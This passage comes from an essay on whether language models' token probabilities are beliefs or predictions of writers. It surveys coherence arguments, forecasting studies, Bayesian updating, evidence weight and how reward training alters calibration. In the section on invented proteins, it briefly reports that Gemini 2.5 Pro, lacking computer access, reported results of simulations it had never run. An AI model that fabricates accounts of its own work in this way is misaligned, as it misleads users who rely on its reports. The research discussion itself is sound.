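The sum depends only on how often the writer affirms true claims and false ones, not on the chance that p is true. It is 1.1 for an ordinary person who affirms 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. It is 1 for an expert who affirms 98% of true claims and 2% of false ones, and also for someone who answers by tossing a fair coin.

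Predictions can be coherent even when the writers disagree. If every writer answers every question, and each writer's answers are consistent with one another, the shares of writers who affirm each claim obey the rules of probability. The predictions can become incoherent when different writers answer different questions. Suppose that one author has written only that city A is bigger than city B, another only that B is bigger than C, and another only that C is bigger than A. A perfect predictor of these authors gives each statement a probability of 1, although the three can't all be true.

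### Dutch books and accuracy

One of two well-known arguments that incoherent credences are a fault uses bets. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p, and treats these as fair prices for bets. A bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 if p is true and another that pays $1 if p is false, for $0.60 each. She pays $1.20 and exactly one ticket wins, so she loses $0.20 whether or not p is true. If her credences were both 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from her for $0.80 and collect $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that, for any finite collection of claims, someone can make a Dutch book against a set of credences if and only if the credences are incoherent.

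A person could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but that wouldn't make her credences any more sensible. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument about accuracy that doesn't involve money. Suppose each credence is penalized by its squared distance from the truth, as in the Brier score. Credences of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p have a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether p is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5 either way, so they are always closer to the truth. With this penalty, for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every possible case, and no set has a lower penalty than a coherent one in every possible case.

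Neither argument counts against a prediction of what writers will say. Suppose 60% of people affirm p and 60% affirm not-p. Changing both probabilities from 0.6 to 0.5 would make a believer's degrees of belief more accurate, but it would raise a model's average log loss in predicting people's answers from 0.67 to 0.69 on each question.

### Networks trained on invented authors

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, measured token probabilities in networks whose whole training text they controlled. They made up a language whose only statements are that one of 200 items ranks above or below another, and simulated 15 authors who write in it. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the items and wrote only what she believed. The share of items the authors agreed about varied from 5% to 75%. Betz and Richardson produced 60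 collections of 100,000 texts and trained one network on each, partly by having it fill in missing words. They then left out the word between two items and took the probability of "below" as the network's degree of belief that the first ranks below the second.

Every author was consistent, but the trained networks weren't. Betz and Richardson mention an earlier suggestion that the cause resembles a voting paradox. Suppose three authors rank three items from highest to lowest, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of them put A above B and two put B above C, but only one puts A above C. A network that gave the majority's answer to each question would contradict itself.

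The shares 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are still coherent, since they come from three consistent rankings. They fail one of Betz and Richardson's extra checks, which requires the probability of A above C to be at least the product of the other two, here 4/9. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that this isn't a rule of probability. A network that predicted its writers perfectly could fail this check. But the paradox can't explain every inconsistency. The writers are as ready to write that B is below A as that A is above B, so a good predictor should give both the same probability.

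Betz and Richardson then trained the networks on their own output for 300 rounds. In each round, a network generated texts that started from statements it already assigned a high probability. The researchers kept the most likely texts and trained the network on them, mixing in four sentences by the original authors for every ten of the network's own. The probabilities gradually became coherent. When Betz and Richardson introduced a statement that contradicted something all the authors agreed on, networks that continued this training also adjusted their other probabilities, roughly as a rational believer would.

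Betz and Richardson conclude that such networks can count as agents that revise their beliefs rationally. The procedure resembles a person working out the consequences of her beliefs, but it also replaces most of the 15 disagreeing authors' text with text from a single source, and we should expect a good predictor of one consistent author to be coherent. The training still rewarded only the prediction of text, and the items had no true ranking. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, these networks would have no beliefs, because nothing in their training made truth a standard for their states.

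### Forecasts given in separate conversations

Larger models have been trained on ordinary text, and most tests of their coherence use stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to state the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in a given range. They measured returns in units of the stock's usual daily variation and used four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Combining the ranges gives 14 events, such as a return between −1 and 1. They asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

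For each set of 14 answers, Andrews and Sarkar computed the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar of the bets' face value. This equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, measured by the largest change to any one probability. If a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the bookmaker makes $0.20 on bets with a total face value of $2, or 0.1 per dollar, and changing both probabilities to 0.5 moves each by 0.1. In one of their examples, a model gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The last should be the sum of the first two, 0.7833, and the guaranteed profit is about 0.011.

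The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a typical set of Mistral's answers coherent would require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

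Andrews and Sarkar also added a short irrelevant note to the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, which raised its incoherence by up to a factor of ten. Notes that made it less coherent included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. One of the largest increases came from a note in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

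That last note accompanied every question, so it may have caused incoherence by pulling the answers for both an event and its complement towards 0.7. If each answer moved a tenth of the way there from 0.5, both would become 0.52 and add up to 1.04. The model would then resemble the agreeable people who affirm both p and not-p. This doesn't explain why mentioning coffee should matter.

Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar contrast in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They tested three models on forecasting questions about politics, technology and other subjects, with ten scenarios for each of three rules: equivalent events should get the same probability, the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives should add up to 1, and a narrower event should never get a higher probability than a broader one that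 includes it. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions within one chat, the failures fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They describe their study as one of explicitly stated beliefs, though their method also allows for token probabilities.

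Filbry and colleagues take this to mean that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't keep a common representation from one chat to the next. Coherence within a chat is weak evidence of credences, because a model that has already written 0.6 for an event can read that number and subtract it from 1, as could someone with no opinion about the event. Coherence between chats would be better evidence, since it would have to come from information stored in the network, but the models did badly on it.

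The contrast fits the writer reading, on which each chat has one forecaster and a new chat may have a different one. A defender of the credence reading can reply that people also contradict themselves when asked related questions on different days. But people often do so because they have forgotten their earlier answers or changed their minds, whereas GPT-OSS-120B's answers didn't fit together even though it gave the same answer to all five repetitions of a question 95% of the time. These answers were numbers the model wrote out, so the result is only indirect evidence about its token probabilities.

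### Comparing the numbers with what the evidence supports

The rules of probability also govern how a believer should respond to evidence. Bayes' rule combines how likely a hypothesis was beforehand with how well it predicts the evidence. The result, called the posterior, is the credence a rational believer would then have. In a simulation where a researcher sets all the probabilities, she can calculate the posterior exactly and compare a model's numbers with it.

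Dixon did this with the token probabilities of two small OpenAI models, and the raw probabilities are more relevant to the dispute than his corrected ones. He measured the entropy of each set of probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly over the options. The correlation between the entropy of the raw probabilities and that of the exact posterior was about −0.001. After correction it was 0.742. So the raw probabilities did not spread out more when the evidence left more doubt, although a rational believer's would.

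Dixon's estimates also depended on the order of the prompt, which shouldn't matter to a rational believer with the same information. When the prompt gave the evidence before defining the possible states, the estimates for 24 cases stayed within a preset margin 70.8% of the time for one model and 81.3% for the other, compared with 93.8% and 100% after ordinary rewording. The token probabilities also differed from the model's stated ones, although one believer answering the same question in two ways should favour the same option. On 200 short market reports, the option with the highest token probability matched the reference answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the stated probabilities.

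Filbry and colleagues used invented proteins to test the posteriors that models state. The prompt listed eight classes of protein, the starting probability of each, and how likely each was to produce various experimental results. The model then chose experiments, saw their results and wrote down a probability for every class. The prompt contained every number needed to calculate the exact posterior, but five models that answered without working through the problem gave probabilities far from it after a few experiments. They ended up giving the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner did when choosing its own experiments.

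Models that could reason in writing before answering came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal reasoner. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro without access to a computer reported results of simulations it had never run. With access, it wrote and ran a suitable program and matched the ideal reasoner. These results show that a model can work out what a rational believer's credence should be, but the numbers models gave without writing out a calculation suggest that they didn't have that credence beforehand.

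### How much evidence a number stands for

Even a rational believer's state of mind can't always be captured by one number. Suppose that someone has no idea how a coin is biased, and treats every possible bias as equally likely. After n flips with k heads, her credence that the next flip will be heads should be

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

A believer who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has credence 0.5 that the next flip will land heads if she has seen one head in two flips, and also if she has seen 20 heads in 40. If she then sees 16 more flips, 12 of them heads, her credence rises to 14/20 = 0.70 in the first case but only to 33/58 = 0.57 in the second, because she had more evidence to begin with.

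Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models keep track of the amount of evidence behind a prediction, which they call its weight. They showed nine open models the results of 64 coin flips, either listed in order or summarised as a count of heads and tails, then added new flips and measured how far the models' estimates moved. A rational believer would treat the list and the summary as the same evidence, and give each as much weight as 64 new flips. The estimates came from token probabilities in the six smaller models and from sampled answers in the three largest.

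The models treated the list as worth between 20 and 53 flips and the summary as worth between 9 and 151, depending on the model and on how Li and colleagues asked for the estimate. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the models with 8 billion. In another comparison, Li and colleagues picked lists and summaries that led a model to almost the same estimate, then followed both with the same 16 flips. In five of the six smaller models, one estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. Whether the estimate moved further after the list or after the summary depended on the model.

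The results also depended on how Li and colleagues asked for the number. After 64 written-out flips, the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to heads on the next flip followed the share of heads fairly closely, but its estimate of how many of the next 100 flips would be heads hardly moved. When the prompt instead reported that a source had given a certain chance of heads, the estimate followed that figure and the next-flip probability did not. The difference was smaller in the larger models. The difference is easier to explain if token probabilities are predictions of what a writer would say, since the next flip continues somebody's record, while the estimate answers a question. But that reading doesn't imply there should be a difference, because a competent person who had to estimate would also look at the record.

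Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of the evidence and work out each answer afresh from the text. Their proposal is supported by the fact that when three models wrote out their reasoning, including the counts, 64 flips were worth between 58 and 67 in either form. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one hidden number predicts a capable model's answers may still hold for the cases they tested, but such a number needn't show how the model will respond to new evidence. The coin is also a problem for Hofweber and colleagues' claim that stronger beliefs are harder to give up, because even for a perfectly rational believer, how far a credence moves depends on the evidence behind it as well as on its size.

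### Incoherent believers and coherent predictors

A person who has a credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p is irrational, but she still has credences. Hofweber and colleagues contrast her with a toaster, which isn't irrational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. They think coherence norms can apply to a model tuned for truthfulness, and they treat whether models meet those norms as a separate empirical question. So incoherence doesn't rule out credences, especially when it is as small as GPT-OSS-120B's was without the irrelevant notes.

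They also argue that the norms of coherence don't apply to a model trained only to predict text, because its training text contains contradictions and requiring coherence would interfere with learning it. This holds for agreeable writers, for whom the best predictions are 0.6 for p and 0.6 for its negation. But contradictory text doesn't always call for incoherent probabilities. If 70% of authors affirm p and the rest deny it, the best predictions are 0.7 and 0.3, which are coherent.

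Incoherent probabilities of "Yes" can also come from coherent credences. Working back from the agreeable writers' 0.6 to the chance that p is true gives (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for not-p, so the two chances add up to 1. A model's probabilities of "Yes" could likewise be incoherent predictions based on coherent credences. That incoherence would count against treating the probability of "Yes" as the model's credence, but not against the model having credences.

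Coherent probabilities don't show that a model has beliefs either. A model that perfectly predicted one flat-Earther with consistent opinions would give coherent probabilities without needing any opinion of its own about the Earth.

The sum h + f offers a sharper test than coherence alone. A researcher could ask about many claims and their negations, first with a prompt that suggests an agreeable writer and then with one that suggests a careful expert. On the writer reading, the two probabilities of "Yes" should add up to about 1.2 for the agreeable writer and 1 for the expert, whatever the claim. On the credence reading, changing the writer shouldn't change the sum, even if the model's credences don't add up to 1. The researcher wouldn't need to know which claims are true, because c cancels out of the sum. The cancellation assumes that the supposed writers affirm negated sentences as readily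 as plain ones, so she would need to check that separately.

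## What post-training does to the number

The calibration of base models depends on log loss. For most assistants people use, developers continue training with a reward instead of log loss. This further training can change the probability of an answer without giving the model new information about the question, so evidence from base models doesn't necessarily apply to assistants.

### Why a reward favours certainty

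Suppose a network cannot distinguish between the yes-or-no questions in a large set, and "Yes" is right for 70% of them. The network has to give "Yes" the same probability q for every question. Under log loss, its average penalty is −[0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)]. If developers instead give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q.

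| Probability of "Yes" | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.696 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.70 |

Log loss is lowest at q = 0.7. At 0.99 it is more than twice as high, because in 30% of cases the right answer had a probability of only 0.01. The reward keeps rising until q reaches 1, because moving probability from "No" to "Yes" replaces answers that are right 30% of the time with answers that are right 70% of the time.

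A reward for each answer, even one that penalises wrong answers, can change which reply is best, but it never makes a mixture of replies better than the best single reply. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2 and "I don't know" scores 0. If "Yes" is right 70% of the time, it scores 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1 on average, so the best policy is to say "Yes" every time. If "Yes" is right only 60% of the time, it scores −0.2 on average, and the best policy is to say "I don't know" every time.

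### What is left of the earlier probability

In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, so the probability doesn't usually go all the way to 1. With the usual penalty, multiplied by a strength β, there is an exact solution. The best new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward ÷ β). For two answers, it is simplest to write this in log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

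new log odds = old log odds + (difference in average reward) ÷ β.

Suppose a calibrated base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, so its log odds are 0.85. The average rewards are 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No". With β set to 1/3 for illustration, training adds (0.7 − 0.3)/β = 1.2 to the log odds. The probability of "Yes" rises to 0.89, although the model has no more information about the question than before.

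This formula helps to explain a finding by Kadavath and colleagues, who briefly tested an assistant they had made by training their base models on human feedback. It looked very miscalibrated, which they thought unsurprising, because reward training tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. But raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads the probabilities out again, made the assistant fairly well calibrated on three different tests.

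The next table applies the formula to several starting probabilities, still with β at 1/3, and then raises the temperature to 2.5.

| Base model's probability, assumed calibrated | After reward training | After raising the temperature to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

The temperature almost reverses the effect of training on middling probabilities and leaves the high ones somewhat too low. Kadavath and colleagues did not do this calculation, but it shows how one setting could correct most of the distortion, because a moderate reward stretches all the log odds by roughly the same factor and a higher temperature shrinks them again.

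The temperature repair depends on raters rewarding answers in proportion to how likely they are to be right. Suppose the gap in reward between "Yes" and "No" is three times as large on medical questions, because raters prefer firm answers there. If the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, training could raise it to 0.99 on medical questions and 0.89 elsewhere, and no single temperature would bring both back to 0.7. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reward training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix. This matters more now that developers also use rewards to teach models to reason at length.

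### Comparing models before and after

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes calibration curves for the model before and after post-training, and is an early and much-cited source for the contrast between them. Nakkiran and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models' next-token predictions are calibrated. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) cites it among papers with some evidence that chat models are overconfident.

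A before-and-after comparison can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because post-training usually includes both example answers and rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the two by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model, the second was trained on example answers, and the third was trained on example answers and then on people's preferences between pairs of replies, using a method called direct preference optimization. When the models answered in full sentences, the preference-tuned one was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated.

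We would expect this from their theory of calibration. Training on example answers still scores the model by log loss on the next token, but preference tuning doesn't. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning, though it doesn't rule it out. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that calibration depends on the kind of loss rather than on tuning in general.

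*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) also suggests that tuning doesn't in itself harm calibration. It compared models that answer questions about images with their fine-tuned versions. Accuracy and average confidence both rose after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some sets of questions but improved on more.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale.

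Part of that improvement follows automatically from higher accuracy. A model that always puts a probability of 1 on its answer has a calibration error of 1 minus its accuracy, so the error shrinks as the model gets more answers right, even if it gets no better at judging its own answers. In the group of GPT-4 answers that were 93% correct, overconfidence couldn't have exceeded 0.07, and it was 0.03. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted this limit for the overconfident models in their study and saw little relation between accuracy and calibration beyond that caused by the limit.

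### Overconfident, but still informative

If a model always gave its best guess a probability of 1, its probabilities would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Plaut and colleagues tested whether chat models do this by giving 14 of them multiple-choice questions from five collections, telling them to reply with only a letter, and recording the probability of the letter chosen. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones weren't better calibrated.

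For most of the models, the AUROC (here the chance that a right answer has a higher probability than a wrong one) was well above the 50% expected from guessing, and it rose with accuracy.

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

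A model that put 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one would be miscalibrated, but its probabilities would separate the two perfectly. Plaut and colleagues therefore conclude that tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty but doesn't erase it. They didn't test the base versions of the same models, though, so we can't tell from their results how much information tuning removed. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, yet their AUROCs differed by 16 points. Something other than ability affects how informative the probability is, possibly differences in tuning.

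The remaining information has practical value. Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers to choose a probability cut-off for each model, and counted any answer below it as declining to answer. With 1 point for a right answer, none for declining and −2 for a wrong one, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. They acknowledge that using only multiple-choice questions simplified the problem, because each answer is a single token. Outsiders can't read the token probabilities of many closed models and have to approximate them by sampling, so there is less evidence about the most capable systems.

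One of Plaut and colleagues' five question collections was TruthfulQA, which is built from popular errors. If a chat model's probabilities followed the popularity of answers, its wrong answers there should often have received the highest probabilities. But the average AUROC was 66.6%, close to the 68.5% on a broad collection of exam questions. The models could see the answer options, which also helped base models on TruthfulQA, so tuning may not be the reason. Still, the result counts against the idea that these assistants predict what an average person would say.

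### Dice and cards

When there is no right answer, a reward for correctness gives no guidance. Toney-Wails and Wails tested such cases with ten prompts, including coin tosses, dice and random picks from a set, and compared the probabilities of GPT-4.1's and DeepSeek-Chat's replies with the known chances. Every reply was valid, counting a few partial ones that they accepted, but the probabilities were far too concentrated. Told to roll a six-sided die, both models answered "4" in every sample. GPT-4.1 gave its answer an average probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt said the die was fair, instead of the correct 0.17.

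Explicitly asking for a random choice sometimes moved the probabilities further from uniform. When the prompt told DeepSeek-Chat to pick a playing card uniformly at random, its average probability for the card it chose rose from 0.6 to 0.994. A uniform choice would give each card a probability of about 0.02.

The arithmetic of rewards doesn't fully explain this. If raters accept every face of the die equally, the rewards are equal, and the formula above leaves the old probabilities unchanged. A preference for "4" would then have to come from the base model or from some other feature of the training. Toney-Wails and Wails didn't test base models, so their study shows that assistants' probabilities can be far from known chances, but it doesn't show that post-training caused the gap. Rewards can't fix the problem either, because a rater who sees a single "4" can't tell whether the model would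 have said "4" every time.

For requests of this kind, Wagner and Abend suggest that the model should write out the chance of each option instead of relying on the probabilities of its replies. A program could then make the random choice.

### A category error or a loss of calibration

Wagner and Abend think it is a category error to call the overconfidence of tuned models a calibration failure, and they regard that overconfidence as evidence for their theory.

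Wagner and Abend apply the theory to a 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues, who compared how firmly a model words its answers with how likely it is to give them. If a model always gives the same date for an economist's birthday but adds that it isn't sure, Yona and colleagues call this "unnecessary hedging", because the answer never varies. Wagner and Abend reply that the model may be right to hedge, since even its best guess can be unlikely to be correct.

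Wagner and Abend seem right about this case. Treating the frequency of the answer as the model's confidence would penalise the model for honestly labelling an answer as a guess. But their theory fits the aim of reward training better than the resulting probabilities. A model that always gave its best guess would assign that answer a probability of 1, whereas the probabilities in Plaut and colleagues' study varied with correctness. Tuned models are also not always overconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had tuned models reason step by step, the models were underconfident on school arithmetic problems, as base models were, but overconfident on competition mathematics.

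Wagner and Abend's argument also depends on how the program chooses a reply. If it samples replies according to their probabilities, a model that puts 0.7 on the best answer will give a worse one 30% of the time, so developers have good reason to push the 0.7 towards 1. But if the program always picked the most probable reply, the model could keep its calibrated 0.7 and still be right 70% of the time. Wagner and Abend describe such predictors, which learn a distribution and then apply a rule for choosing from it. Reward training builds the choice into the probabilities, which is a design decision that other developers could make differently.

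Picking the most probable string is less attractive for long replies, because that string is often dull or poor text and its probability depends on its wording as well as its meaning. So the argument for building the choice of reply into the probabilities is strongest for essays and weakest for the single-token answers that researchers use to measure confidence.

Researchers who want to repair calibration can also accept much of what Wagner and Abend say. Raising the temperature converts a measure of how readily the model gives an answer into an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, which can be useful even if the original measure wasn't faulty. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a conversion that uses the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence without changing the tuned model's parameters. This makes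 sense if the base model still gives the 0.7 that reward training changed to 0.89. But the base model's number may reflect ordinary writers' mistakes, which the tuned model has learned to avoid.

Other methods change the training instead, by rewarding a model for stating an accurate probability, as *ConfTuner* does. The model can then give its best answer every time and write "70%" beside it, even if the answer's own probability stays above 0.7.

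### Whom is an assistant predicting?

For a base model, the writer is whoever would plausibly have produced the text so far. After post-training, one assistant answers nearly every prompt. Wagner and Abend describe this change with the rules they use to turn a writer's beliefs into text. The probability that the writer follows a given rule depends on how common the rule is in general and on how well it fits the prompt:

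P(rule | prompt) ∝ P(rule) × P(prompt | rule).

On their account, reward training changes the first factor, P(rule), while worked examples in a prompt change the second. In the earlier coin example, where the writer may be reporting the toss or guessing, a 40% chance of a guess gave "heads" a probability of 0.82. If reward training raises the chance of a guess to 95%, that probability becomes 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.985, although the writer's belief that the coin landed heads is still 0.7.

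The writer reading can describe a tuned model as predicting an assistant who tries to give the best answer, but this claim is less substantive than the one it makes about base models. A base model's 0.2 on "Yes" can be wrong, because other people write the texts it predicts. Example answers also give a model outside text to predict, but reward training doesn't supply any text for the probability to match. If a tuned model puts 0.9 on "Yes" and the program draws replies at temperature 1, the model will answer "Yes" nine times out of ten, so the 0.9 can't be wrong as a prediction of the model's own conduct.

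Someone who has decided to answer "yes" can be certain that she will say it while doubting that it's true. Her certainty comes from the decision, not from evidence about the question. Wagner and Abend cite Li and colleagues (2024), who argue that training on human feedback turns language models from models of the world into agents, which plan better but model the world less well. If that is right, the probability of an assistant's answer is closer to a decision than to a prediction or a belief, though it still carries information left over from both.

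After post-training, token probabilities can still be read, to some extent, as predictions of what a writer would say if the network represents the assistant as a character and works out what that character would say. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that a chat model is more confident in an answer marked as its own than in the same answer from a user. This gives some support to the character explanation, since assistants tend to stand by what they have said. But reward training could produce the same behaviour without the network representing any character.

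### The training that is supposed to create beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues see reward training as one of the main ways a language model could come to have beliefs, because raters can reward truthfulness. They also describe how this training shifts next-token probabilities from those learned from text to those that earn a higher reward, and they define the model's credences by these same probabilities. So the training that is meant to give a model credences also moves their measure away from the chance of being right.

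In the example with β at 1/3, the assent ratio for a claim rises from 0.7 to 0.89, although the claim is still true in only 70% of such cases. The average Brier penalty in these cases is 0.21 for a credence of 0.7 and about 0.25 for a credence of 0.89. If truth is the standard for credences, as Hofweber and colleagues hold, then rewarding true answers has made this credence worse.

The rise from 0.7 to 0.89 follows from the way raters reward single answers and needs no change in how the model weighs the evidence about the claim. Similarly, a person who learns that a quiz gives no credit for hedging will start to answer "yes" every time, and we wouldn't say that her confidence has risen. Those who read the probabilities as degrees of belief could still be right that the model has credences and has become overconfident, as people often are.

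They could instead correct the ratio, for example by raising the temperature. But their definition would then lose one of its advantages, that it applies to any model without adjustment. Someone would have to choose the temperature for each model by comparing its answers with an answer key, and the resulting credence would depend partly on the key.

Hedges raise a further difficulty. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model's expressions of certainty should match its credence, and suggest that a mismatch is a kind of incoherence. Suppose a tuned model almost always answers "Yes" when asked about a claim that is 70% likely on its evidence, then adds that it isn't sure. Its assent ratio is close to 1, so by their standard the hedge is a fault. It would be more natural to say that the hedge is accurate and the ratio measures something other than credence.

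Their argument about truth can still hold if they give up the assent ratio for such models. Rewards for truthfulness might make truth the standard for a model's internal states, while the probability of "Yes" shows only what the model does with those states when it has to answer. A stated probability would then be better evidence of the credence, provided that developers reward the model for stating it accurately.
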